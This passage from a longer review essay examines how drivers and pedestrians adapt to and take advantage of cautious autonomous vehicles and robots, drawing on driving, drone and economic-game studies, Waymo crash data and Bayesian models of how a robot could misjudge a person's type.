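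In their drone experiment, the evidence for a change is weaker. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path. The drone tried to go first, but always backed off once a person came within a set distance. Over 25 crossings, people increasingly insisted on going first. The drone spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (t = −1.45). The published p value of .09 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .18. A study of eleven people could easily miss a moderate change. The researchers had also demonstrated the drone's behaviour beforehand, so some participants may have known before the first crossing when it would yield.

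### From lost influence to a wrong inference

None of these robots drew a false conclusion about a person's type, because none tried to infer it. The car in the 2022 study took the driver's goals from the game's scoring, and its ability to make people slow down faded.

Suppose a car infers driver types using the earlier response model, in which timid drivers yield 80% of the time and assertive ones 20%. If it met one of the 21 people who yielded in the first highway round and passed in the last, it would put the probability that she is timid at 80% from the first round alone and at 20% from the last alone. If it kept a running belief across rounds, its conclusion would depend on when she switched. Four yields followed by eight passes would give odds of 256 to 1 that she is assertive, while eight yields followed by four passes would give the same odds that she is timid.

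This step assumes that the car treats yielding as a sign of the driver's type and that the driver's yielding rate falls below the 50% tipping point. A smaller drop would weaken the car's influence without reversing its conclusion. The step also assumes that the driver wants the same things in the last round as in the first, which the fixed scoring makes plausible but doesn't guarantee.

Alternatively, the first reaction may have been the misleading one. A driver who cared only about her score might have yielded in round one because she didn't know whether the car would stop. Calling her timid would have been wrong, and her later behaviour would have corrected the mistake. When someone's reactions change, at least some of them are a poor guide to that person's type, but the change doesn't show which ones.

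Drivers also had a reason to look for ways around the car, because it was rewarded for slowing people down. People have less to gain from learning the habits of a robot whose probes hardly inconvenience them, so they may learn more slowly or not at all.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), an experiment with a real vehicle, comes closer to showing an actual inference error. In it, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle that sometimes slowed down and sometimes kept going. From their behaviour, the researchers estimated how many seconds of delay the pedestrians would accept to avoid being in the same spot as the vehicle. The best estimate was 3 seconds. The vehicle's own software assumed 100, and Soni and Fox would expect people to accept something like millions of seconds to avoid a real collision.

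They offer several explanations. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and the penalty may partly reflect discomfort at a near miss rather than fear of a crash. The pedestrians also knew that a safety operator was on board and could stop the vehicle. Three crossings ended in emergency stops, and all the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. A car that relied on the 3 seconds alone would infer that these people hardly care about being hit, when they may have been relying on the operator to prevent it.

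The participants had read about the operator beforehand, so they didn't need to learn this from repeated crossings. Soni and Fox don't report how behaviour changed over the 20 crossings, and their method would make such a change hard to see. The vehicle started closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one they lost, so conditions differed between early and late crossings.

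### When experience makes people more careful, or changes nothing

Experience doesn't always make people bolder. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied pedestrians in virtual reality who could cross in front of an approaching automated car. In four out of five trials the car stopped for them, and in the rest it slowed only because of a traffic light further on. Depending on the block of trials, the car showed no signal, a slowly pulsing band of light or flashing headlights. Either signal came on whenever the car slowed, whether or not it was going to stop for the pedestrian, and nobody told participants what the signals meant.

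The analysis covers 29 people with 90 trials each. They had 14 collisions, 11 of them when the car flashed its headlights. All but one of the collisions came in the first two of the three blocks. In trials where the car stopped, people over time waited longer before stepping out when it showed a signal, and less time when it showed none. Lee and colleagues conclude that people learned not to rely on the headlights alone. The difference between signals is harder to assess because its published statistic is in the trillions, which suggests that the calculation was unstable. Separate tests found a change over trials for each signal, but the direction of each change comes from the plotted averages.

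A robot would largely miss this learning if it recorded only whether people crossed, and not when they set off. When the car was not going to stop for them, between 52% and 66% of people crossed, and that share changed little over the trials. But those who crossed set off sooner as the trials went on, which was safer. Depending on its response model, a robot that recorded this change might have mistaken it for impatience.

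What people learn also depends on how reliable the robot's signals have been. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which a car reliably signalled when it would yield, and over a series of encounters people came to depend on the signal. When the car then signalled that it would yield but kept going, about 30% of them collided with it.

The clearest null result comes from *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In weekly sessions, 40 students watched videos of an approaching automated car and were asked to press a key if they would cross. The car always stopped 2.5 metres short of the viewer, whatever it did on the way. Someone who had learned this could have crossed every time, but the students' decisions stayed stable over the weeks, so they apparently didn't use the rule.

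The test was weak. Participants were in no danger of being hit, they saw a new light design each week for only eight trials, and one of the four published p values is 2.09, which is impossible. Other work using simulated scenes found the opposite. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, report a learning effect over time among 20 people deciding whether to cross in front of a driverless car.

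Averages can also hide changes in individuals. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, a driving-simulator study, found significant changes in more than 90% of participants, but they adapted in different ways, leaving the size of the overall effect unclear. People also need enough contact with a robot to learn about it. In a small pilot in TRL's *GATEway Project*, a few drivers felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated vehicle, but most judged the gap in front of it as they would any other. The researchers suggested that drivers had seen too little of such vehicles to treat them differently.

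### Why did the reaction change?

A driver who used to brake for the car's nudges and now doesn't may have changed for one of three reasons. She may have learned the robot's rule, so she expects the car to back off if she holds her speed. She may have habituated, meaning that her reaction weakened with repetition without her learning any rule, as people living by a railway stop noticing the trains. Or her goal may have changed, for instance because she has a new job and is always in a hurry. The car should revise its estimate of her type only if her goal has changed, because in the other two cases she is the same driver.

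In studies of robots that give people advice, these causes are hard to tell apart. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot prompted people to stand up and move during breaks. In the second session, fewer people stood up immediately, and they spent less time active. The researchers suggest that the novelty had worn off, that people had realised the robot would give no feedback on what they did, or that they felt less need to be polite to a familiar robot. The first explanation is close to habituation and the second to learning a rule. The third is closest to a change of goal, because people who feel less need to be polite care less about complying. One participant in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) felt better prepared as the sessions went on but reflected less, because the conversations had become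 predictable. This participant may have learned the pattern, become bored with it, or both.

For the lane change, three observations would help distinguish the causes. In the first row of the table, the car nudges equally often with and without its indicator on. It always completes the merge after a nudge with the indicator and always backs off after one without it.

| Observation | She has learned the rule | She has habituated | Her goal has changed |
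|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator shows whether the car will merge | She yields when it is on and holds her speed when it is off | She reacts less to both kinds of nudge | She yields less to both kinds of nudge |
| The nudges stop for a month, then start again | She holds her speed from the first nudge | She brakes again at first | She holds her speed from the first nudge |
| She drives with no robot nearby | She drives as she always has | She drives as she always has | She drives differently, for example faster |

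Each test has weaknesses. She might forget the rule in a month, or find a completed merge so alarming that she never gets used to it. Someone can also do all three at once, so a single test could miss part of the explanation. But a car that ran all the tests could judge much better whether its old estimate of her still holds.

None of the driving studies ran tests like these, but their results fit some explanations better than others. The scoring never changed in the 2022 study, so participants had no obvious new goal, though they may have become more impatient or competitive. General tiredness with the task probably doesn't explain why the effect faded in the 2025 study, because the car that modelled drivers' adaptation kept its effect over just as many rounds. Habituation to the nudges themselves is still possible, because drivers found that car harder to predict, and people get used to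 varied events more slowly than to repeated ones.

The in-person driving offers better evidence than the online study that people learned the rule. Habituation weakens an existing reaction, so a habituated driver would keep driving in her lane. Sagheb and colleagues report that their drivers anticipated the car's merge and avoided it, for example by changing lanes and passing on the other side. A driver can only do that if she expects the merge. The online participants could only choose to yield or pass, so people who had learned the car's pattern would have given the same answer as people who had stopped caring about its merges.

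## Do drivers and pedestrians take advantage of automated vehicles they expect to yield?

The drivers in the simulator studies had twelve or more encounters in which to learn how the automated car behaved. On real roads, people who have heard that automated vehicles always stop may step or pull out in front of the first one they meet.

The vehicle will be misled about a person in this way only if the person expects it to yield and exploits that expectation, and the vehicle then treats the behavior as evidence of what the person is like in general. Researchers have often asked about the expectation and sometimes measured the exploitation, but they have seldom measured whether the vehicle drew the wrong conclusion about the person.

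### The crossing game

The best-known prediction comes from *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018; first published online in 2016), an urban planning paper that uses game theory to analyse how pedestrians and self-driving cars interact. It models a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian and the car each do best by going first, but giving way is better for both than a collision.

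UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* describes pedestrians as weighing the time they save by crossing now against the chance of injury or death. Drivers rarely want to run anyone over, but one might be drunk or looking at a phone. Millard-Ball's summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), observes that on most streets pedestrians therefore let cars go first even when they have the right of way.

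Some invented payoffs show how the argument works. Each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff first and then the car's, measured in seconds lost.

| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −10 | −1,000,000, −100,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or she waits and the car keeps going. Waiting loses her 10 seconds and being hit counts as losing 1,000,000, so crossing is better for her only if the chance that the car keeps going is below 1 in 100,000. If one human driver in a thousand fails to stop, she loses 1,000 seconds on average by crossing, so she waits. If she is sure that an automated car will stop, she expects to lose nothing by crossing, so she crosses, even though she is just as afraid of being hit.

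Local custom can also shift that estimate. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that where pedestrians normally wait, drivers don't expect anyone to step out, so crossing is more dangerous and waiting makes more sense. A car that yields on every street would override such customs.

Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to learn that they can make an automated car slow down by stepping into the road. He also expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane. Automated cars might cut in front of one another, because each can count on the other to brake. He compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Some people might keep driving manually, because other road users can't be sure that a human driver will stop. The argument applies only where the car has enough distance to brake. Roboticists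 call the extreme case the freezing robot problem, in which a robot yields to everyone and makes no progress.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assign payoffs to a similar game. A cyclist at a zebra crossing meets either a human-driven or an automated car and can tell which it is. Riding across in front of a car that stops is worth 20 to the cyclist, being hit while riding is worth −500, and yielding is worth between 3 and 8. In the solution where the human driver and the cyclist both vary their choices, the cyclist yields to human-driven cars 94% of the time and rides out in front of every automated one. The human driver keeps going only 2.7% of the time, but this small risk is enough to make the cyclist usually yield.

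Michieli and Badia's result for automated cars was almost certain from the start, because they chose payoffs that make stopping better for the automated car even when the cyclist is already waiting. They also tried fining cyclists 15 for riding across. This cuts the payoff for riding across from 20 to 5, still more than the 3 the cyclist gets for yielding to a car that stops anyway. The fine works in their revised game only because they also raised the payoffs for yielding and made continuing better than stopping for the automated car.

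In the first game, cyclists collide with human-driven cars in about one encounter in 590 and never collide with automated cars. Collisions therefore become rarer as automated cars become more common, even though cyclists take priority from them every time. If real traffic worked like this, a good safety record would be no evidence that people refrained from taking advantage of automated cars.

### What drivers said in 2016

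According to The Irish Times' *Aggressive drivers see autonomous cars as easy prey*, an early survey found that aggressive drivers were looking forward to automated cars because they thought they could easily cut in front of them. The London School of Economics and the tyre company Goodyear surveyed about 12,000 drivers in 11 European countries.

*Autonomous Vehicles Negotiating a Place on the Road* (Tennant, Howard and colleagues, 2016) found that more combative drivers were more open to automated vehicles. The researchers suggested that these drivers "perhaps" saw the vehicles as easier to deal with than humans. The study scored openness from 14 survey answers on matters such as safety, reliability and how easy the vehicles would be to deal with, and used 12 other answers to rate drivers from co-operative to combative. Its summary doesn't report any question about whether people intended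 to cut in.

One British focus group participant expected automated cars to stop and planned to take advantage of this and "mug them right off". The researchers held six focus groups with 48 people in total, although the newspaper report said there were dozens of groups. Another British participant expected the cars to be so polite that they would never cut anyone off, and some participants imagined that human drivers would start driving better themselves. These participants expected automated cars to yield, but they disagreed about how human drivers would respond.

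A quarter of survey respondents said that they sometimes, usually or always force their way in when two queues of traffic merge. Of this group, 64% were in the more open half of the sample, which implies about 45% for everyone else. If these drivers later cut in front of automated cars more than other people do, a car that classified them as assertive would be right, because they already push in front of human drivers. A cut-in would mislead the car if the driver would have waited behind a human driver, but the survey can't show how common such drivers are.

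### Games against a machine

Economists can measure exploitation directly by paying people to play games in which one player can gain at the other's expense. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 online participants, who each played once against either an anonymous person or an AI system and were told which. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had, and the researchers told participants that its developers wanted it to reason much as humans do.

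In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. Among second players who had been trusted, 75% chose the equal split when their partner was human, but only 34% did when it was an AI.

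Participants who made this choice knew that their partner had already cooperated, so doubt about the AI can't explain the difference. Beforehand, 79% had expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83% had expected the AI to.

The game of Chicken is more like an encounter on the road. If both players give way, each gets 70 points. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither does, both get nothing. Participants gave way to 69% of human partners and 56% of AI partners. Pushing on scores more on average if the other player gives way more than 40% of the time, and the AI gave way about 69% of the time. More than half of the participants therefore gave way to the AI even though they would have scored more on average by pushing on.

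In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. The table gives the share who cooperated in each study. In the Trust and Reciprocity games, it counts only players deciding whether to return a partner's cooperation.

| Game | 2021, human partner | 2021, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
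|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| Reciprocity | 43% | 22% | – | – |

Stag Hunt is the only game in the table in which betraying a cooperative partner loses the player money. In that game, the difference between human and AI partners was small and not significant, so people apparently wanted the gain, not just to beat a machine. In Reciprocity, the partner first takes a risk with no possible profit, and the participant then either takes all four stars or splits them evenly with the partner. When the partner was an AI, 78% took all four.

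The Trust result is very strong statistically. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken results are weaker. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and neither difference would reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. In four further experiments, which used different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, more people gave way to it than before, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

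These games show a motive for exploiting machines that isn't part of Millard-Ball's argument. In his argument, pedestrians walk out because a car that always stops poses no risk. The players expected about as much cooperation from the machine as from a person, so they faced about the same risk, but they still treated the machine worse. In the Reciprocity game, people who had taken everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI. A driver dealing with an automated car may have both motives, because the car is predictable and can't give him an angry look.

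People in Japan didn't show the same pattern. In the Trust game, they cooperated slightly less with the AI than with humans, but the difference was not significant. A small effect could still exist, since across both games 61% cooperated with an AI they had reason to think cooperative and 69% with a human. Those who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues had predicted some exploitation in Japan, though possibly less than in the United States. The difference between the countries is clear in the Trust game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

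The games also give a rough estimate of how badly a robot could misjudge people. Suppose a robot learned from games between people how often the second player betrays a first player who trusted them, then used that rate to judge how selfish its own partners were. In the American data, it would expect betrayal 25% of the time and meet it 66% of the time. It would conclude that selfish people were far more common than they are, even though its partners came from the same pool as the people it had learned from. The error would be much smaller in Japan, with betrayal expected 34% of the time and met 44% of the time. A model of how people respond that worked in one country could therefore lead a vehicle to misjudge people in another.

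*Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), a press release from the researchers' university, LMU Munich, goes beyond the experiments when it concludes that drivers who let other people go first won't do the same for a self-driving car. Each participant made one anonymous choice on a screen for at most a few dollars, so nobody could crash, hold up a queue or meet the same partner again. The 2025 paper does describe a road situation with the same structure as the experiments. Two cars meet where a broken-down truck narrows the road, and they can pass each other if both slow down. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through and force the other to brake.

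### People near real and simulated vehicles

Studies with vehicles suggest a milder effect. In the GATEway study, TRL had participants overtake and pull out at junctions in a driving simulation of London's Greenwich Peninsula, and varied the share of automated vehicles in the traffic. Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don't 'bully' autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that drivers pulled into smaller gaps when the traffic contained more automated vehicles, but were not clearly more willing to pull out in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a conventional one.

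If drivers were taking advantage of automated cars in particular, they would have taken smaller gaps mainly in front of those cars, and they didn't. Their lack of experience with such cars may explain this, and TRL's Nick Reed said that people might also have found automated vehicles hard to recognise. The cyclist in Michieli and Badia's game could always tell which kind of car was coming, and would otherwise have to treat every car with some caution. So the study's reassuring result may hold only while automated vehicles are unfamiliar or look ordinary.

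For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues made a Volkswagen look driverless by hiding its driver in a costume shaped like a car seat and adding fake sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers. In early 2015 they drove it past pedestrians and cyclists on the Stanford campus, in a study that covered 67 people. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, and they handled the encounter smoothly except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out.

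This is weak evidence against exploitation. At the crossing where the researchers interviewed people, pedestrians already had the right of way, so they had little to gain by taking advantage of a driverless car. The team was testing a method for studying such cars and did not set out to measure exploitation.

People respond when a vehicle signals that it will stop. In *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), a yellow signal meant the vehicle had detected the pedestrian and would stop if they stepped into its path. Pedestrians immediately walked out, assuming they had priority, and waited less than they did with no signal. When the researchers added a blue signal for groups of vehicles that would not stop, pedestrians waited significantly longer, both at the kerb and in the middle of the road.

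The researchers interpret the response to the yellow signal as people taking advantage of a cautious vehicle. It could also be cooperation, since people knew from the signal what would happen if they crossed. In either case, the vehicles' signals affected how boldly people crossed. If a vehicle estimated people's boldness without accounting for its signal, it would classify the same crowd as bold one day and timid another, depending on which signal it showed.

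In the experiment by Soni and Fox, pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle won 43%. This split doesn't reliably measure how much pedestrians gained from expecting the vehicle to be careful, because the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to help whichever side had lost, which pushes the results towards an even split. The instructions also told participants that the vehicle might try to pass in front of them, so they had reason to doubt that it would yield.

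The emergency stops, in which pedestrians were testing the safety operator, are better evidence of exploitation, but they occurred in only three of the 540 crossings.

### What robotaxi crashes can show

By 2026, people in several American cities were encountering driverless cars with no safety operator on board. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed crash reports from the robotaxi company Waymo covering mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. It focused on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period.

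| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In one crash, an SUV cut off a Waymo, and after the Waymo stopped, the SUV reversed into it twice. The driver plainly meant to hit the car but gained nothing by doing so, so this looks more like hostility than exploitation. In other crashes, three drivers turned left across a Waymo's path and four oncoming vehicles crossed into a Waymo's lane. These drivers may have expected the Waymo to brake for them, but they may equally have misjudged the distance or not seen the car.

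The rear-end crashes don't fit well with the idea of exploitation. Six of them happened while a Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, which suggests that at least some drivers don't expect these cars to yield, or aren't paying enough attention to react in time.

LMU Munich's release suggests that in crashes like these, some drivers may recognise an automated vehicle and expect it to give way, while the vehicle predicts the usual compromises between drivers. The release gives no data for this conjecture, but it comes closer than the other sources to describing a wrong inference on a real road. Waymo's crash reports can't settle the question because they record how the vehicles moved, not what the other drivers expected.

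Crash reports also leave out almost all successful exploitation. If a driver pulls in front of a robotaxi and it brakes in time, the driver gains a place and there is no crash to report. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers cut in on a Waymo once every hundred miles. That would make about a million cut-ins over the period of the review. Even if all 78 serious crashes had started with a cut-in, they would account for fewer than one in 12,000 cut-ins. Crash reports therefore can't show whether cutting in is common, rare or increasing.

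Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and Understanding AI found that when the cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. This supports the premise that they are cautious, but it doesn't show how other drivers use that caution.

Robotaxis' own sensors would record the cut-ins that end harmlessly, but even a high count would be hard to interpret. Cautious cars tend to leave larger gaps, and drivers pull into large gaps whoever is behind them. To show that drivers exploit robotaxis because they recognise them, researchers would have to compare how often drivers cut in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars when the gap size and speed are the same and the traffic is similar.

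### What a vehicle would wrongly conclude from a cut-in

Suppose a robotaxi judges whether a driver is timid or assertive by whether the driver cuts in, using a response model built from recordings of human traffic. In that traffic, again with invented figures, assertive drivers take a gap of a certain size 40% of the time and timid drivers take it 5% of the time. If the robotaxi starts from even odds, one cut-in raises the probability that the driver is assertive to 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%.

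Now suppose timid drivers have come to rely on robotaxis to brake, so they take the same gap in front of one 30% of the time, while assertive drivers still take it 40% of the time. A cut-in is then mainly evidence that the driver trusts the car to brake, and the correct probability that the driver is assertive is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%. If the same driver cuts in on two separate occasions, the robotaxi's estimate rises to 98%, but the correct figure is 64%.

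The mistake does little harm if the car only needs to predict whether this driver will cut in again, since he probably will, whatever his type. As with the commuter, it does more harm when the car needs to move into his lane and wrongly predicts that he won't let it in. If the car leaves more room for drivers it classifies as assertive, it also makes the next cut-in easier.

A car can make a larger mistake about a pedestrian. The woman in the crossing game steps out in front of an automated car to save 10 seconds. If the car assumes that she sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it won't stop, as she would with a human driver, it will infer that she would wait less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours, to avoid being hit. If she actually puts the chance at one in a million, she might be willing to wait up to 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. The car's upper limit on how much she values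 her safety is then 1,000 times too low, because it overestimated the risk she saw by the same factor.

Once the car concluded that she hardly minds being hit, it would expect her to walk out in front of ordinary traffic too, and would see little chance that she would ever wait for it. But with the payoffs in the table, she would wait if she thought there was even a 1 in 50,000 chance that the car wouldn't stop.

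## Can the robot model how the person adapts?

The car misjudged the commuter because none of its driver types was both timid and used to seeing it retreat. Its designers could add that type. Suppose the car starts with three equally likely types: a timid driver who is new to it, an assertive driver, and a timid driver who has learned that it backs off. The table shows its belief after she yields to three of ten nudges and refuses seven, the same result that left the two-type car 99.6% sure she was assertive.

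| Driver type | Yields to a nudge | Chance of these ten reactions | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid, new to the car | 80% | 0.0000066 | 0.2% |
| Assertive | 20% | 0.0017 | 43% |
| Timid, has learned that the car backs off | 30% | 0.0022 | 57% |

The false certainty is gone, but the car is now close to undecided, and more nudges will barely help because rates of 30% and 20% are hard to tell apart. If she really yields to 30% of nudges, the average evidence from each one for the true type over "assertive" is:

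0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.028 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the car would need about 106 nudges. At one nudge per working day, that is about five months.

The car needs a different probe. Her habit applies only to nudges, so the new type should predict that she yields to 80% of real merges, like any timid driver. A merge then gives 0.83 nats of information on average, about thirty times as much as a nudge. A car that scores its actions by expected information gain would now choose to merge, because after the ten nudges it expects about 0.27 bits from a merge and 0.01 bits from another nudge.

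It would also have a practical reason to merge, because it now estimates a 54% chance that she makes room. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for a successful merge, −1 for a refused one), the expected payoff of an attempt is about +0.08. The two-type car's estimate for the same attempt was about −0.6. If she makes room twice, the odds that she is timid reach 21 to 1.

All this depends on the designers guessing the habit roughly right. If they assume that drivers who know the car yield to 45% of nudges when the real figure is 30%, "assertive" still fits her responses better, and the car's estimate eventually converges on it. Any guess between 20% and about 41% would fit better than "assertive".

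### A driver who changes during the encounters

A completed merge also shows the driver that the car doesn't always retreat, so she may start braking for nudges again. A fixed third type can't represent this change or the weeks in which she picked up the habit. The response model needs a rule for how she moves from one way of reacting to another.

Suppose a timid driver is new to the car at first. After each encounter, she has a one-in-five chance of catching on, and from then on she yields to only 30% of nudges. An assertive driver yields to 20% throughout. The table compares this model with the two earlier ones on the same twelve reactions in different orders.

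| Reactions | Two fixed types | Three fixed types | Timid driver can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 yields, then 8 refusals | 256 to 1 for assertive | 1.7 to 1 for timid | 19 to 1 for timid |
| 8 refusals, then 4 yields | 256 to 1 for assertive | 1.7 to 1 for timid | 8 to 1 for assertive |

The models with fixed types use only the number of yields, so the order doesn't affect their inferences. With the learning rule, yields followed by refusals suggest a timid driver who has caught on to the probing. Refusals followed by yields are evidence against that explanation, because drivers in this model never learn to yield more.

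Sagheb and colleagues set out a general version of this idea in the 2025 paper that reported the longer driving study. They assume that a person's action depends on the visible situation and on a hidden strategy, such as driving defensively. The strategy changes according to the person's rules for reacting, for example "slow down if the car merges, otherwise accelerate". The rules are hidden as well, and they also change in response to what the robot does:

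- action = function of the situation and the strategy
- next strategy = function of the situation, both sides' actions, the strategy and the rules
- next rules = function of the situation, both sides' actions and the rules

The robot sees the situation and keeps a belief about the strategy and the rules. This makes the problem a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is visible and part is hidden. A robot that solved it would maximise its total reward over all encounters, so it would consider both what an action reveals about the person and how it changes them. In the commuter example, the car would expect a retreat today to reduce its future reward, because retreating makes her less likely to brake next week.

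Exact solutions are impractical for most real tasks. Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods amount to simplifications of this process. The leader-follower planner leaves out the rules and assumes that the driver knows the car's plan in advance. Another group of methods keeps a hidden strategy but holds the rules constant, and assumes that the robot will learn everything hidden at the next time step. A robot that plans on that assumption has no reason to probe, because it expects to get the information anyway.

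In one of their simulations, the driver at first responds to the car, but starts taking the initiative once the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver goes back to responding. Over 100 encounters, a car that modelled this change slowed the driver more than the leader-follower car did and had fewer collisions. But it considered only two rules, "moves first" and "moves second", which were the only ways the simulated driver could behave. The designers of a real car would have to guess which rules drivers might follow.

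### Results with people

For the drone study, Sagheb and colleagues devised a simplification in which the drone assumes it will learn everything hidden after two steps instead of one. The hidden rules are the person's estimate of what the drone is trying to achieve, and the drone gets a bonus for keeping that estimate uncertain. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding only when a person came very close and yielding from further away.

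The participants crossed this drone's path 25 times, as they did with the earlier drone that always backed off at the same distance. The fixed-distance drone spent significantly more time backing up (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001). The test implies 328 pairs of observations, but 11 people with 25 crossings each would give 275, so it is unclear what counted as one observation. Repeated crossings by the same person also aren't independent. The difference is large enough that it may well remain significant under a stricter test, but it came from making the drone hard to predict, which didn't require the drone to learn anything about the person crossing its path.

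In the longer driving study, the car that modelled adaptation used an approximate solver for the full decision process. The 20 drivers made less progress with it than with the leader-follower car or its noisy version, both on the highway and at the intersection (p < .001). At the intersection it also had fewer collisions than either of the other cars, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car.

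The noisy car was meant to test whether unpredictability alone would keep drivers from working around it. But drivers found the noisy car easier to predict than the car that modelled them, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of modelling people from the benefit of being hard to anticipate. The degrees of freedom also suggest that the tests treated the 600 rounds with each car in each setting as if 600 different people had driven them, which makes the p values too small.

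These studies measured how well the robots influenced people, but didn't check whether the robots' beliefs about each person were correct. A car can slow a driver down for thirty rounds even with a crude model of her. The results are good evidence that planning for adaptation helps a robot influence people who have met it many times, but only indirect evidence that it would recognise a timid driver who has stopped braking.

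### Learning the rule from data

A designer could try to fit the rule for how people learn to recordings of people learning, rather than guess it. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. They represent what a person currently believes about the robot or wants from the task as a set of numbers, called an internal model. A neural network updates these numbers after each observation. Because the recordings show only people's actions, training adjusts the network to make those actions as probable as possible, assuming that people act nearly optimally given what they believe at the time.

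Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners, whose true internal models they knew, and the network's predictions of those models improved as it fitted the actions better. Then 12 people learned to steer a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. The software made the arm drift in one direction, and people had to learn to correct for it. They fitted the network to these recordings and tested it on ten other people, who each used the arm once on their own and once while the robot altered their commands to teach them about the drift, exaggerating it at first. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones when the robot taught them (p = .001), although they didn't feel that they controlled or understood the arm any better.

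In this study, the robot knew where people wanted the arm to go, so it could attribute a bad command to a misunderstanding of the arm. In other simulations, the person's goal or preferences could change, but the person understood the arm perfectly. Tian and colleagues never had the robot infer both what the person wanted and what they understood at once, as the car must. A network in which the commuter learns that the car retreats would fit her drop from 80% to 30% just as well as one in which she becomes less timid. Even unlimited recordings of nudges alone can't show which network is right.

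The modelled person also plans as if the robot were doing nothing. This suits someone who doesn't notice the robot's help, but not a driver watching a car edge towards her. Tian and colleagues add that the network needs a lot of data and may fail with unusual people. The network also learns an average over all participants. If people have a bias that the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will adjust its other parameters to compensate, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways.

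### Adaptability as a hidden trait

Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed a much smaller model, the bounded-memory adaptation model, which needs only one number per person. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains it with a person and a robot moving a table together, which they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. Each way of doing the task is a mode. If the two follow different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called their adaptability. Someone with an α of 1 almost surely switches, and someone with an α of 0 always keeps to their own mode.

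In this model, the person works out the robot's mode from only its last k steps. People have limited memories, and the restriction also keeps planning manageable, because the full history would keep growing. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) uses the same model for robots that share control with a person.

A robot can probe for adaptability. In an example from *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a robot's goal is to guide a user to the better of two bottles. It first moves straight towards both and uses the user's reaction to estimate their adaptability, α. If the user turns out to be adaptable, the robot guides them to the better bottle.

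The model also plausibly explains the commuter's behavior. Suppose the two modes are "the car goes first" and "the driver goes first". Each time the car retreats, it switches to "the driver goes first", and an adaptable driver switches with it. The commuter stops yielding because she is adaptable, so the model predicts that she will yield again once the car starts completing its merges. An assertive driver with a low α would make neither change, so a few completed merges would show which kind of driver she is.

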